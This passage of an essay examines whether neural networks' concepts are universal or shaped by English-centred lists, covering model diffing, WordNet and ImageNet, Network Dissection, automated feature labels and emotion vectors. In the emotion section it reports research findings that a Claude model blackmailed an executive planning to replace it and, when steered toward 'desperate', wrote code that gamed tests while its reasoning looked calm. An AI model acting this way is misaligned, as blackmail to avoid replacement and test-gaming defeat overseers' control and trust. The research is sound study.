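- **Repetition.** They trained five crosscoders, varying the random seed and the size of the reserved parts. The CCP feature appeared in all five and the American one in four, but the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three.

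The steering results are the most convincing, since they show that the features influence what the models write. They are weaker evidence for the American feature, because suppressing it had no notable effect. Amplifying a feature can make a model write things it otherwise seldom would, so the American feature's role in Llama's ordinary answers remains unclear. The CCP feature probably contributes to Qwen's usual refusals, since both amplifying and suppressing it had an effect.

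The transfer test is much weaker. A Llama feature for floating islands also got the top score of 5, because the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" instead of writing about islands. Qwen presumably knows what a floating island is, so a top score may mean only that the linear map failed to translate the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept a similar point about the political features. An exclusive feature is a direction in one model with no simple linear counterpart in the other, so Llama may still understand the party's positions well.

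Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found another CCP feature in the DeepSeek model. They present this as a replication, but DeepSeek made that model by further training a version of Qwen3-8B, so the feature may come from Qwen3-8B. In the OpenAI model, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not expected this feature, but they had expected the political features because of earlier research on censorship in a DeepSeek model.

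Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) cautions that the method does not reveal whether such features come from deliberate choices by the developers or from the models' training data. Either way, the features seem to have more to do with the positions a model takes than with how it categorizes the world. Two people can agree on what a government's position is but disagree on whether to repeat it. The result is good evidence that models from different countries can differ in their politics, but only weak evidence for the relativist claim that they have different concepts.

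The screening also affected which differences were found. Most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag those related to harmful content, such as censorship, bias and deception. Anthropic explains the method by comparing a model's exclusive features to words like the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country. The filter would probably have excluded a harmless concept of that kind.

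## WordNet and ImageNet as the list of concepts a network may have

Jiralerspong and Bricken found their features first and filtered them afterwards. In many studies of image networks, researchers instead start with a list of category names, called the concept vocabulary, and look for parts of the network that match a name on it. They can find only categories on the list, and much of the list comes from WordNet, an English dictionary project.

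The psychologist George Miller started WordNet at Princeton University in 1985. It groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into *synsets*, each a set of synonyms that stand for one meaning. The noun synsets form a hierarchy of kinds, in which "dog" falls under "canine", "canine" under "carnivore", and so on up to "animal" and "entity". WordNet leaves out prepositions, including "in" and "on", which divide spatial relations differently from Korean verbs.

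Miller's group wanted WordNet's hierarchy to fit theories of how people store concepts in memory, but it also contains much that is peculiar to English and its speakers. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* (Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari, 2001) checked the hierarchy's upper levels against formal rules of classification. It found the Fall of Adam and Eve listed under "event" next to general kinds such as "miracle". It also found biological groups such as "chordate" listed under "animal" next to "prey" and "captive", which describe an animal's situation rather than its kind.

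### From a dictionary to a set of photographs

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out in *ImageNet* to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with photographs, so that programs could learn to recognize objects. Their first version covered 12 branches of the hierarchy: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. These branches contained 5,247 synsets, about one in fifteen of the total, and 3.2 million photographs. Most later research uses a subset of 1,000 categories that the organizers of an annual competition selected.

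Each step in building ImageNet involved a choice that could favor one culture's categories.

| Step | What Deng and colleagues did | How culture enters |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing categories | Took synsets from 12 branches of WordNet | A category with no English name cannot appear |
| Finding photographs | Searched the web for each synset's English words and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian | Translation adds photographs of English categories, but no new categories |
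| Checking photographs | Paid online workers to decide whether each photograph fitted the synset's definition | Workers could reject a photograph, but not the category |

The last step also removed photographs on which the workers disagreed. For example, when six workers looked for a Burmese cat in three pictures, they were unanimous about only one. A picture with two "yes" votes and no "no" votes was 97% likely to show a cat, but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat, so the researchers collected more votes for the harder category. Independent checkers later found that 99.7% of the photographs in a sample were correctly labeled. This shows that the photographs fit the definitions, but not that people divide the world by those definitions.

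Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* that the voting may have erased cultural differences, because people who disagree about a picture may have different ideas of what is typical of the category. They also found that ImageNet's categories are more specific than those people use. For 447 categories, they compared ImageNet's label with the label people gave to the same pictures. On average, ImageNet's labels were 10.61 steps below the top of WordNet's hierarchy, and people's labels were 8.92.

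The difference is less than one standard deviation, and Deng and colleagues intended something like it. They knew that people who label pictures quickly tend to choose a middle level, such as "bird" instead of "sparrow" or "vertebrate", and presented ImageNet's greater detail as an advantage. They were proud of its 147 dog categories, which Liu and colleagues give as an example of the problem. This detail is useful for training a program to tell breeds apart, but it makes the list a poor inventory of everyday concepts.

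The comparison doesn't show a difference between cultures, because people gave their labels in English. Liu and colleagues mention a picture of a koto, a Japanese instrument, that English speakers called an instrument. They expect that Japanese speakers would have said "koto", but they did not test this. Other research has found such a difference. Tzeltal speakers use a more specific word for the same vine than American undergraduates do, so no single level of detail suits everyone.

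### How Network Dissection names a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a fixed list of concepts to name the parts of image networks automatically. The list came from Broden, a dataset that combines several collections of photographs people had labeled pixel by pixel. Broden has about 1,200 labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors.

"Network Dissection" reduced every label to an English word and ignored position, so a "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". A program also gave each pixel one of eleven color names, which correspond to the basic color terms of English. The label "blue" therefore covers both light and dark blue, for which Russian has separate basic words.

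In the networks that Bau and colleagues studied, each unit produces a map of the image that shows how strongly the unit responds in each region. They named a unit in five steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's map for each.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
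4. Compare the marked regions with the labeled regions (*masks*) for each category. The score is the *intersection over union*, which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with both numbers added up over the images.
5. Name the unit after the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit responds mostly to lamps and the images contain one million pixels, so that the unit's marked region covers 5,000.

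| Label | Pixels with the label | Pixels shared with the unit | Pixels in either | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 0.20 |
| Ceiling | 40,000 | 1,800 | 43,200 | 0.042 |
| White | 200,000 | 3,000 | 202,000 | 0.015 |

"Lamp" and "ceiling" both pass, and the unit is labeled "lamp". "White" covers 60% of the unit's region but scores lowest because most white pixels lie outside that region.

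The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since a unit's region and a mask of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that using other cutoffs changes how many units get a name but not which networks have the most named units.

Suppose another unit responds only to the light blue that Russians call *goluboy*. Its 5,000 pixels are all *goluboy*, and the images contain 6,000 such pixels. With a *goluboy* label, the unit would score 5,000/6,000, or 0.83, an excellent match. But the list has only "blue". If 80,000 pixels are blue, the unit scores 5,000/80,000, or 0.06, and the method names it "blue". If 150,000 pixels are blue, it scores 0.03 and gets no name, so the researchers would count it as uninterpretable. Either way, they would not learn that the network separates light blue from other blues.

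The same arithmetic limits the scores for every broad category. A unit's region covers about 0.5% of the pixels, so its score for a label that covers more than 12.5% of them cannot exceed 0.04, however well the unit detects the category.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only as well as its data, and that a unit for a category missing from Broden will score badly. They asked online workers whether the method's labels described the pictures that each unit responded to most. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the labels in the last layer tested, but only 37% in the first, where units respond to simple patterns. For the same units, they accepted 91% of the labels written by people in the last layer and 82% in the first, so Broden was missing many names for simple patterns. In one middle layer, a person described a unit's pattern as "horizontal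 lines", while the method's label was "crosswalk".

The matches that the method finds depend on the network's units as well as on the list. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated one layer's vectors, which mixes the units without losing information. The number of different labels that matched a unit fell by 80%. If the list were so broad that any mixture of units matched something, the rotation would have made little difference.

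### Longer lists of words

*Concept activation vectors* let researchers add a category without outlining any pixels. To add "striped", a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones, and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's vectors for the two sets. The direction that best separates them stands for "striped". The researcher then checks whether moving the network's state slightly along that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Someone could collect pictures of *goluboy* (light blue) things just as easily, so the category doesn't need an English name. But the researcher still has to think of the category first, and with few examples the classifier may separate the two sets by some other difference.

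*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names neurons without using labeled pictures. It runs a collection of pictures through both the network under study and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each picture, and each neuron is named after the word whose scores best match its activity across the pictures. The list was usually the 20,000 most common English words.

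Oikarinen and Weng describe these concepts as unrestricted, since anyone can change the list. Their results show how much the choice of list matters. They tested the method on the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet, where each neuron stands for one category, so its correct name is known. They then measured how close in meaning the name chosen by the method was to the correct one, with 1 for identical names.

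| List of possible names | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet's own category names | 0.97 |

Longer lists did better, but the names the network was trained on did far better than any of them, partly because a list of single words has no entry for "sea lion". For hidden layers, nobody knows the right list, so researchers can't tell how much of a poor match is due to the network and how much to the list.

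Oikarinen and Weng found that the names fitted about 65% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. They also note that the method sometimes picks too general a concept. The method is also limited by the distinctions CLIP makes. If CLIP gave the same scores to *goluboy* and *siniy* pictures, adding the two words to the list would not help separate them.

### What a match with WordNet proves

When a network has trained on ImageNet's labels, finding those categories in its last layer shows only that the training worked. Its hidden layers are more informative. Bau and colleagues cite a network that learned to classify photographs of places and developed a unit that detects table lamps, although its labels named only places. Detecting lamps evidently helped it tell rooms apart. This supports the universalist view, but only for learners with similar tasks, because people chose which kinds of place the network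 had to distinguish.

A network trained without labels can still depend on WordNet's list of concepts. Developers often train such networks on ImageNet's photographs and ignore the category names. These photographs include many breeds of dog because WordNet has many words for them, and representing the differences between breeds is likely to help the network during training.

Language models raise a similar problem. Researchers can look for WordNet's hierarchy in a model's vectors by checking, for example, whether dog breeds lie closer to one another than to other mammals, and mammals closer to one another than to birds. If a model trained on English text passes, it has learned how English speakers classify animals. The people who compiled WordNet learned the classification from the same language, and WordNet itself may be in the model's training data. A pass therefore cannot show that every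 learner would get this hierarchy from the world. A failure is also hard to interpret, since there may be good reasons for a model to represent "prey" separately from "chordate".

A more informative comparison would use two lists and a model of a different language. Linguists in Wrocław built a Polish wordnet from scratch, and Zhou and colleagues have compared a Polish language model with models of other languages. Researchers could check whether the Polish model fits the Polish hierarchy better than it fits a translation of the English one. If it fits both equally well, and the two hierarchies differ, its categories are probably not specifically Polish. The biological levels would be the least useful for this test, because scientists everywhere share them.

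Many wordnets cannot serve as the second list. The Finnish one is a translation of every entry in the English original, so a model's agreement with it would be little evidence about Finnish categories. Liu and colleagues avoided other languages' wordnets because so many are translations and lack concepts specific to their cultures. BabelNet, the multilingual dictionary that Dumas and colleagues used to decide which translations were correct, also has English WordNet at its core, joined automatically to Wikipedia.

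### Removing categories and adding new ones

Some of ImageNet's categories are offensive or impossible to photograph. The full version grew to 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which describe people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, trace part of the problem to WordNet's "stagnant" vocabulary, which dates from the last century. In 2009, ImageNet's makers removed synsets whose definitions marked them as offensive, but they missed many.

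Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students flag every category that was offensive or might cause offense when applied to a stranger, such as those based on religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593. Yang and colleagues considered only 158 of the other 1,239 visual, since a photograph can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example. They planned to delete the flagged categories, which had about 600,000 images, and recommended that developers train only on the 158.

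This removed most of the categories of people but added none. The judgments also came from students in one department, from four countries of origin, and Yang and colleagues note that what counts as offensive is subjective and changes over time. They therefore planned to let users of the ImageNet website report other offensive categories. The problem barely affects the 1,000-category subset that most researchers use, because it has only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

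Liu and colleagues instead had native speakers choose the concepts for their collection, MaRVL, which covers Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. They took 18 broad fields, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that compares languages worldwide. Five speakers of each language then named five to ten things in each field that were common in their culture. Liu and colleagues kept the most popular answers that at least two speakers had given, which left 86 to 96 concepts per language. Other native speakers chose the photographs.

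Of the concepts, 21% were missing from WordNet. The share ranged from 8% for Swahili to 30% for Tamil, and the missing concepts included dosa (a South Indian pancake), Turkish oil wrestling and the *siheyuan*, a Chinese house built around a courtyard. The other 79% were in WordNet, an English dictionary, which a universalist can cite in reply, but an English word may not cover the same things as the word it translates. For example, Liu and colleagues translate the Swahili *leso* as "handkerchief", yet the sentence accompanying their pictures of it describes several people wearing one.

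"Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures" also measures how much MaRVL's new categories affect vision-language models. Native speakers wrote statements about pairs of photographs, and a model had to decide whether each statement was true, so guessing would be right half the time. People were right 96% of the time. Two multilingual models from 2021 scored about 73% on a similar English test based on ImageNet's categories, but between 51% and 58% on MaRVL's five languages.

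Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar content both contributed to this drop, and Liu and colleagues measured the two effects separately for Chinese. When they had the Chinese statements translated into English by hand, the models still scored about 10 points lower than on the English test, so the pictures and concepts were themselves harder. When they translated part of the English test into Chinese, the models lost 16 points, even though the pictures and concepts were familiar.

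MaRVL's method also involves cultural choices. Liu and colleagues fixed the semantic fields in advance and asked for concrete things, which excludes distinctions such as tight and loose fit. Nearly every concept needed a Wikipedia page, a serious restriction for languages with a small Wikipedia. Many of the workers hired through one of their two recruitment services lived in North America or Western Europe. Like ImageNet's makers, they dropped answers that people did not agree on, in this case those given by only one of five speakers.

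### Matching units without names

Researchers can avoid a list of names by matching units in one network directly with units in another. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) did this for image networks that differed in design and training, including some that generate pictures. The method runs the same pictures through two networks and correlates each unit's activation map in one with each unit's map in the other. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. People look at the pictures only afterwards, to see what a matched pair responds to.

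Each set of pictures typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading, skin tone and parts of objects. The matches could also be used to change pictures. Given a photograph of a dog, the researchers searched for an input to a cat-generating network that made its matched units respond as the other network's units had responded to the dog. This produced a cat in the dog's pose without changing the generating network itself.

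*Rosetta Neurons* concluded that some visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world" and that different networks can learn them without labels. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because six of the nine networks had trained on ImageNet's photographs, three of them without category names. The shared concepts for "tench", a kind of fish, included a person's head, hand and shirt. Those photographs evidently often show someone holding a caught fish, so the shared concepts reflect how people photograph the fish as well as the fish itself.

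*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image networks with up to 5 billion. It counted two units as a match only if each was the other's best match. The number of matched units grew more slowly than the networks, roughly as the number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not grow with size. This is a better control than Usama and Chang got from whole-network scores, which showed more agreement between untrained networks than between trained ones.

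Larger networks therefore share more units, but a growing majority of their units have no counterpart. Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for a limited number of units. The most important features each get their own unit, while less important ones share units in combinations that differ from network to network. On this account, an unmatched unit can still carry part of a concept that both networks have, so the falling share of matched units isn't evidence against universal concepts. But a feature's importance depends partly on how often it appears in the training data. Two networks trained on similar data would therefore give the same features their own units, so the matched units could again reflect shared data.

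### Fixed lists in 2025 and 2026

Label-free matching still needs pictures, and those pictures are often chosen using ImageNet's list of categories. To match units across image networks, Dravid and colleagues used a generative network to make 50,000 pictures, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Dosas are not one of those categories, so if two networks each had a unit that responded only to dosas, neither unit would respond to the pictures and the method could not match them. In the same year, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to compare image models with language models.

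WordNet also remains in use. Princeton no longer develops it, but a community project published a new edition at the end of 2025. In *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?*, Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 systems, most of them image generators, could illustrate WordNet's synsets ("cat.n.01" is the label for the first noun sense of "cat"). They also trained a language model on WordNet to propose new entries, and published generated pictures for all of WordNet 3.0.

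These pictures fill the gaps in ImageNet's coverage of WordNet, but they also extend the use of WordNet's list to many more categories. Image generators made them from English names and definitions, and several of the scores used to compare the generators came from CLIP. A network trained on such pictures would learn WordNet's categories as other networks represent them, so its agreement with those networks would be poor evidence that the categories come from the world.

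MaRVL's photographs would work better for label-free matching. Researchers could run two networks on the pictures that Tamil speakers chose, match their units as before, and check whether any matched pair responds to dosas but not to other flat breads. The result would be most informative if neither network had trained on ImageNet, because the gaps in ImageNet's list would then affect neither the training nor the naming.

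## Machine-written feature labels and the case of emotion words

Researchers can have a language model write a new description for each neuron or feature instead of choosing names from a fixed list. They now rely on this method because a large dictionary has more features than people can read through. The descriptions can go beyond WordNet's categories, but they depend on which texts the researchers show the language model, and most of those texts are usually in English.

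Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. Collect texts that strongly activate a neuron, mark how active it is at each token, and ask GPT-4 for a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some text without the activations, and have it predict how active the neuron will be at each token.
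3. Score the explanation by how closely the predictions match the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's announcement of the paper reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the announcement describes most of those neurons as not very interesting.

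Later researchers have mostly labeled the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, and they test the labels more simply. In *detection*, a language model reads a feature's description and some new sentences, and decides which sentences activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the highlighted words in a sentence activate it. Guessing would be right half the time in both. Labeling has also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. By 2026, language models were also choosing which features people look at. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag features related to harmful content.

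### What the score misses

Suppose a feature responds to descriptions of tight-fitting placement, the category named by the Korean verb *kkita*. In English text, most passages that activate it describe something going into a container, so the labeling model writes "putting an object into a container". Researchers then test the label on 50 ordinary texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't. A second test uses 100 texts chosen to distinguish tight fit from containment.

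| Text describes | Feature | Label predicts | Ordinary test | Chosen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cork pushed into a bottle | Active | Active | 45 hits | 25 hits |
| A ring pushed onto a pole | Active | Inactive | 5 misses | 25 misses |
| An apple put in a bowl | Inactive | Active | 2 misses | 25 misses |
| A cup put on a table | Inactive | Inactive | 3 hits | 25 hits |
| Something unrelated | Inactive | Inactive | 45 hits | None |
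| **Score** | | | **0.93** | **0.50** |

The label does very well on the ordinary test but no better than guessing on the chosen one. The ordinary test hides the mistake because it contains few texts about apples in bowls or rings on poles. A label of "tight fit" would score 1 on both tests. The labeling model could have described this category in English, but nothing in the examples suggested it. Korean examples might have helped, because *kkita* would have appeared with both the ring and the cork.

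Real labels have a similar weakness. Andrylie and colleagues scored the labels of their language-specific features, with median scores of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. They print the labels of two English features, one for conversational fillers and one for formal writing, and neither label mentions English. Anyone who took the first label literally would expect that feature to respond to a French conversation too.

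Labels can be too broad or too narrow. One of the OpenAI researchers noticed early on that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. When a judging model used the labels that Andrylie and colleagues tested to pick out the examples that activated a feature, it missed 36% of them, but 85% of the examples it picked were correct. This suggests that those labels were often too narrow, although the judging model may just have been cautious.

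OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples and revise the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. This is the right kind of remedy because it resembles the chosen test in the table, but it can only test distinctions that GPT-4 comes up with. OpenAI also acknowledged that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no words for.

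A label can also predict a neuron's activation without describing what the neuron does in the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons GPT-4 had explained were active on all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether changing a neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even for the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in, error rates were high and changing the neuron had little or no effect.

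### 171 emotion words in a Claude model

Emotion words are a hard case for any labeling method because their meanings differ between languages more than those of most other words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, from April 2026, reversed the order of automated labeling by starting with names and looking for a direction to match each one. The researchers compiled a list of 171 English words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", so their method could not identify a separate direction for an emotion with no English name.

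Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, sets out the procedure in detail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or 205,200 stories, without naming the emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the same model and recorded its internal vectors, starting from the 50th token of each story, when the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is a difference of averages:

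v(e) = average over the stories about e − average over the stories about all 171 emotions

The stories for each emotion cover the same topics, so the subtraction removes most of the topics' effect. The researchers also removed the directions along which the model's vectors varied most in emotionally neutral conversations.

They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first direction matched *valence*, how pleasant an emotion is, and the second matched *arousal*, how agitated or calm it is. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in a 1977 study, the correlations with the human ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

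The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user described taking larger and larger doses of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector less so. Steering with the vectors also changed what the model did:

- **Preferences.** The researchers gave the model pairs of tasks from a list of 64 and asked which it preferred. Adding a pleasant emotion while the model read about a task made it more likely to choose that task.
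- **Blackmail.** In a fictional scenario, the model learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of such scenarios. Adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "anger" also raised it, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.
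- **Cheating.** When a programming task was impossible to complete honestly, "desperate" made the model more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. "Calm" made this less likely.

This is much better evidence than a detection score, because the researchers used each vector to change the model's behavior and the changes mostly fit the vector's name. Anthropic states that none of this evidence shows whether the model feels anything.

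Automated labeling would probably have given these vectors less precise names. Hollowell repeated the extraction with Gemma 2 27B, using new stories by Claude, and then searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the passages that activated each vector most. The same passages kept turning up for sixteen vectors for kinds of fear, and many were about a racing heart. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages. A labeling model given only those passages would probably write the same description for both. Some of the top passages for "desperate" had no emotional content, including some with negations such as "couldn't" and a patent for a combustion engine.

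About 53% of the vectors were most active on a token with little meaning, such as a numeral or a punctuation mark. When a top document contained the name of the emotion, the vector was most active on that word only 6% of the time. The vectors still tracked emotion over longer stretches of text, since all of them were clearly more active on their own stories than on ordinary documents. A researcher who labeled them from their strongest tokens alone could miss this pattern.

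### Grief, regret and anxiety in 2,474 languages

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) is the main comparison of emotion words across languages, covering 2,474 languages from 20 language families. Like the earlier work by Youn and colleagues, it treats *colexification*, the use of one word for two meanings, as a sign that the meanings are close. In Persian, for example, *ænduh* can mean both grief and regret, and in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* can mean both grief and anxiety.

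For each family, they drew a network that linked emotions that shared a word. The networks differed considerably between families, more than similar networks for colors did. In Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Hawaiian, surprise was close to fear. In Tai-Kadai languages, which include Thai, it was close to hope and wanting. Families that were closer geographically had more similar networks, which suggests that contact or common history shapes the meanings of emotion words.

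Every language family nevertheless distinguished emotions mainly by valence and arousal. A word for two emotions usually covers two pleasant or two unpleasant ones, and seldom combines a calm emotion with an agitated one. *Dard* is an exception on arousal, since grief is often subdued and anxiety is not. Jackson and colleagues suggest that these two dimensions come from shared human physiology. As with color, this is agreement among similar learners, since all the speakers in the sample have human bodies.

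*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), a study of affect across languages, points out that dimensions can be the same even if the words that define them differ. The comparison by Jackson and colleagues also depends on a list, since it began with about two dozen emotion meanings under English names. Its networks could not show an emotion word that matched none of those meanings.

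### Which results would survive another list

The Anthropic study used one list of words in one language and had the model write its own stories. Two replications changed the model, the writer of the stories or both, but kept the list. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two small models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus-8B, whose training data is public. The table gives the correlations between the first two principal components and human ratings.

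| Model | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma 4 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The figures in the last four rows are somewhat inflated, because each comes from whichever layer gave the best result, whereas the first two rows use a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The last four rows also use nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. The match with valence is strong in every row. The match with arousal depends on the source of the stories, and was better for both small models with Gemma's stories.

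Valence would therefore probably still appear with a different list. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 even in the vectors Gemma 2 stores for individual words, before any layer has processed the text. This suggests valence is easy to learn from how people use words. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) also found that directions from emotional pictures matched human ratings of valence more reliably than ratings of arousal, though it used only six emotions.

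Arousal is less reliable as the model's second dimension, because its place there depends on which emotions are on the list. When Hollowell reduced the list to 27 words at random, arousal was no longer the second component in two out of three trials, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The model still represented arousal, since a combination of several components matched arousal ratings at 0.89.

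A list from another language could have the same effect. Suppose that stories about grief have an average position of −3 for valence and −1 for arousal, and stories about anxiety −2 and 2. A Dargwa list might have only *dard* for both. If the *dard* stories were split evenly between grief and anxiety, they would average −2.5 for valence and 0.5 for arousal. The valence would still be clearly negative, but the difference of 3 in arousal would be lost. If many words on a list covered emotions that differ in arousal, the second principal component could represent something else. Jackson and colleagues' results suggest that such words are fairly uncommon.

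The evidence from other languages is mixed. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that valence and arousal organized the emotion features of language models in both English and Chinese. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) machine-translated English stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian and extracted the directions again. The arousal directions from different languages were almost unrelated. The valence direction from the translated stories still worked on an English test in mT0, a multilingual model, but not in Qwen. So even valence may not have the same direction for every language within a model. The stories and emotions did not come from speakers of the other languages.

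The groups of similar emotions are the least likely to stay the same. Anthropic's researchers sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, a number they chose. Hollowell did the same for Gemma 2 and found groups for joy, anger and fear that resembled Claude's. The other boundaries changed, even between runs that differed only in their random start. Claude's fear group included astonishment, but Gemma's did not. Language families also differ here, since Austronesian languages associate surprise with fear and Tai-Kadai languages do not.

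In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the unpleasant side of the valence dimension, but only because the list contains more words for unpleasant emotions. Hollowell compared each emotion's position with human ratings of the word and found no tendency for the model to represent emotions as more unpleasant than people rate them.

The steering results would probably hold in some form with another language's list of emotions, so they don't show that English divides emotions correctly. If averaging the vectors for grief and anxiety gives a direction close to *dard*, steering with that direction should also change the model's behavior in a sensible way. Steering would then work with each list's own categories, much as different autoencoders can divide the same internal space. Researchers could check this by having speakers of several languages list emotions and write stories about them without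 seeing the English list. They could then steer the same model with the vectors from each set of stories and compare how well the vectors' names predict the results.

### New words or familiar ones

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose *neologisms*, or new words, to teach machines precise human concepts and to name concepts that only machines have. A good neologism is general enough to be useful in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

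These examples support the first purpose better than the second. People can already ask for longer or more varied answers in plain English, so the new words gave them finer control over familiar concepts rather than names for unfamiliar ones. People would also have to learn a word for a machine concept from examples, well enough to use it correctly in new cases, which is harder than training a model to respond to it.

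People can often express a concept that their language has no single word for. English speakers can understand *Schadenfreude* from the explanation "joy at another's misfortune", and many now use the German word. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) developed a way to find such gaps without a fixed list of categories. They placed Korean and English emotion adjectives in the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent. Using models that had learned both languages, they then measured how close each adjective's vector was to that of the nearest word in the other language. In each direction, words with no one-word translation had weaker matches in at least 94% of the 4,000 ways of comparing the vectors.

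A classifier using these scores ranked a Korean word without an English equivalent above a word that had one 81% of the time, and for English words the figure was 76%. That is good enough to produce a list of candidates for bilingual speakers to check. Researchers could use the same approach on the Anthropic list to find Korean emotions it lacks. But this would miss any concept that no human language has a word for, including those that exist only in machines.

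Anthropic defends using familiar emotion words as labels. When its researchers call a model "desperate", they mean a particular pattern of activity that they can measure and whose effects they can test. Unlike an invented label, the familiar word also helps them guess where the pattern will matter, such as when a model keeps failing at a task or is running out of tokens. Anthropic argues that people who refuse to use psychological terms for models are likely to miss important behavior.

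The familiar word can also mislead. Steering with "desperate" sometimes made the model cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a person watching for the usual signs of desperation would have missed it. In this respect, the pattern differs from what English speakers mean by "desperate." The word reliably describes some of the pattern's effects, but not how it appears in the model's writing.

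It is reasonable to keep a label if it helps researchers predict and control the model's behavior, provided that they also test competing labels. They could write stories about people who are short of time but not distressed, extract an "urgent" vector, and compare its effects with those of the "desperate" vector. If the "urgent" vector made the model cheat just as often, the important category might be pressure in general, and "desperate" would be too narrow a name, in the same way that "putting an object into a container" was the wrong name for tight fit. A new word would be worth learning if it predicted the model's behavior better than any existing word or short description, in English or in another language.
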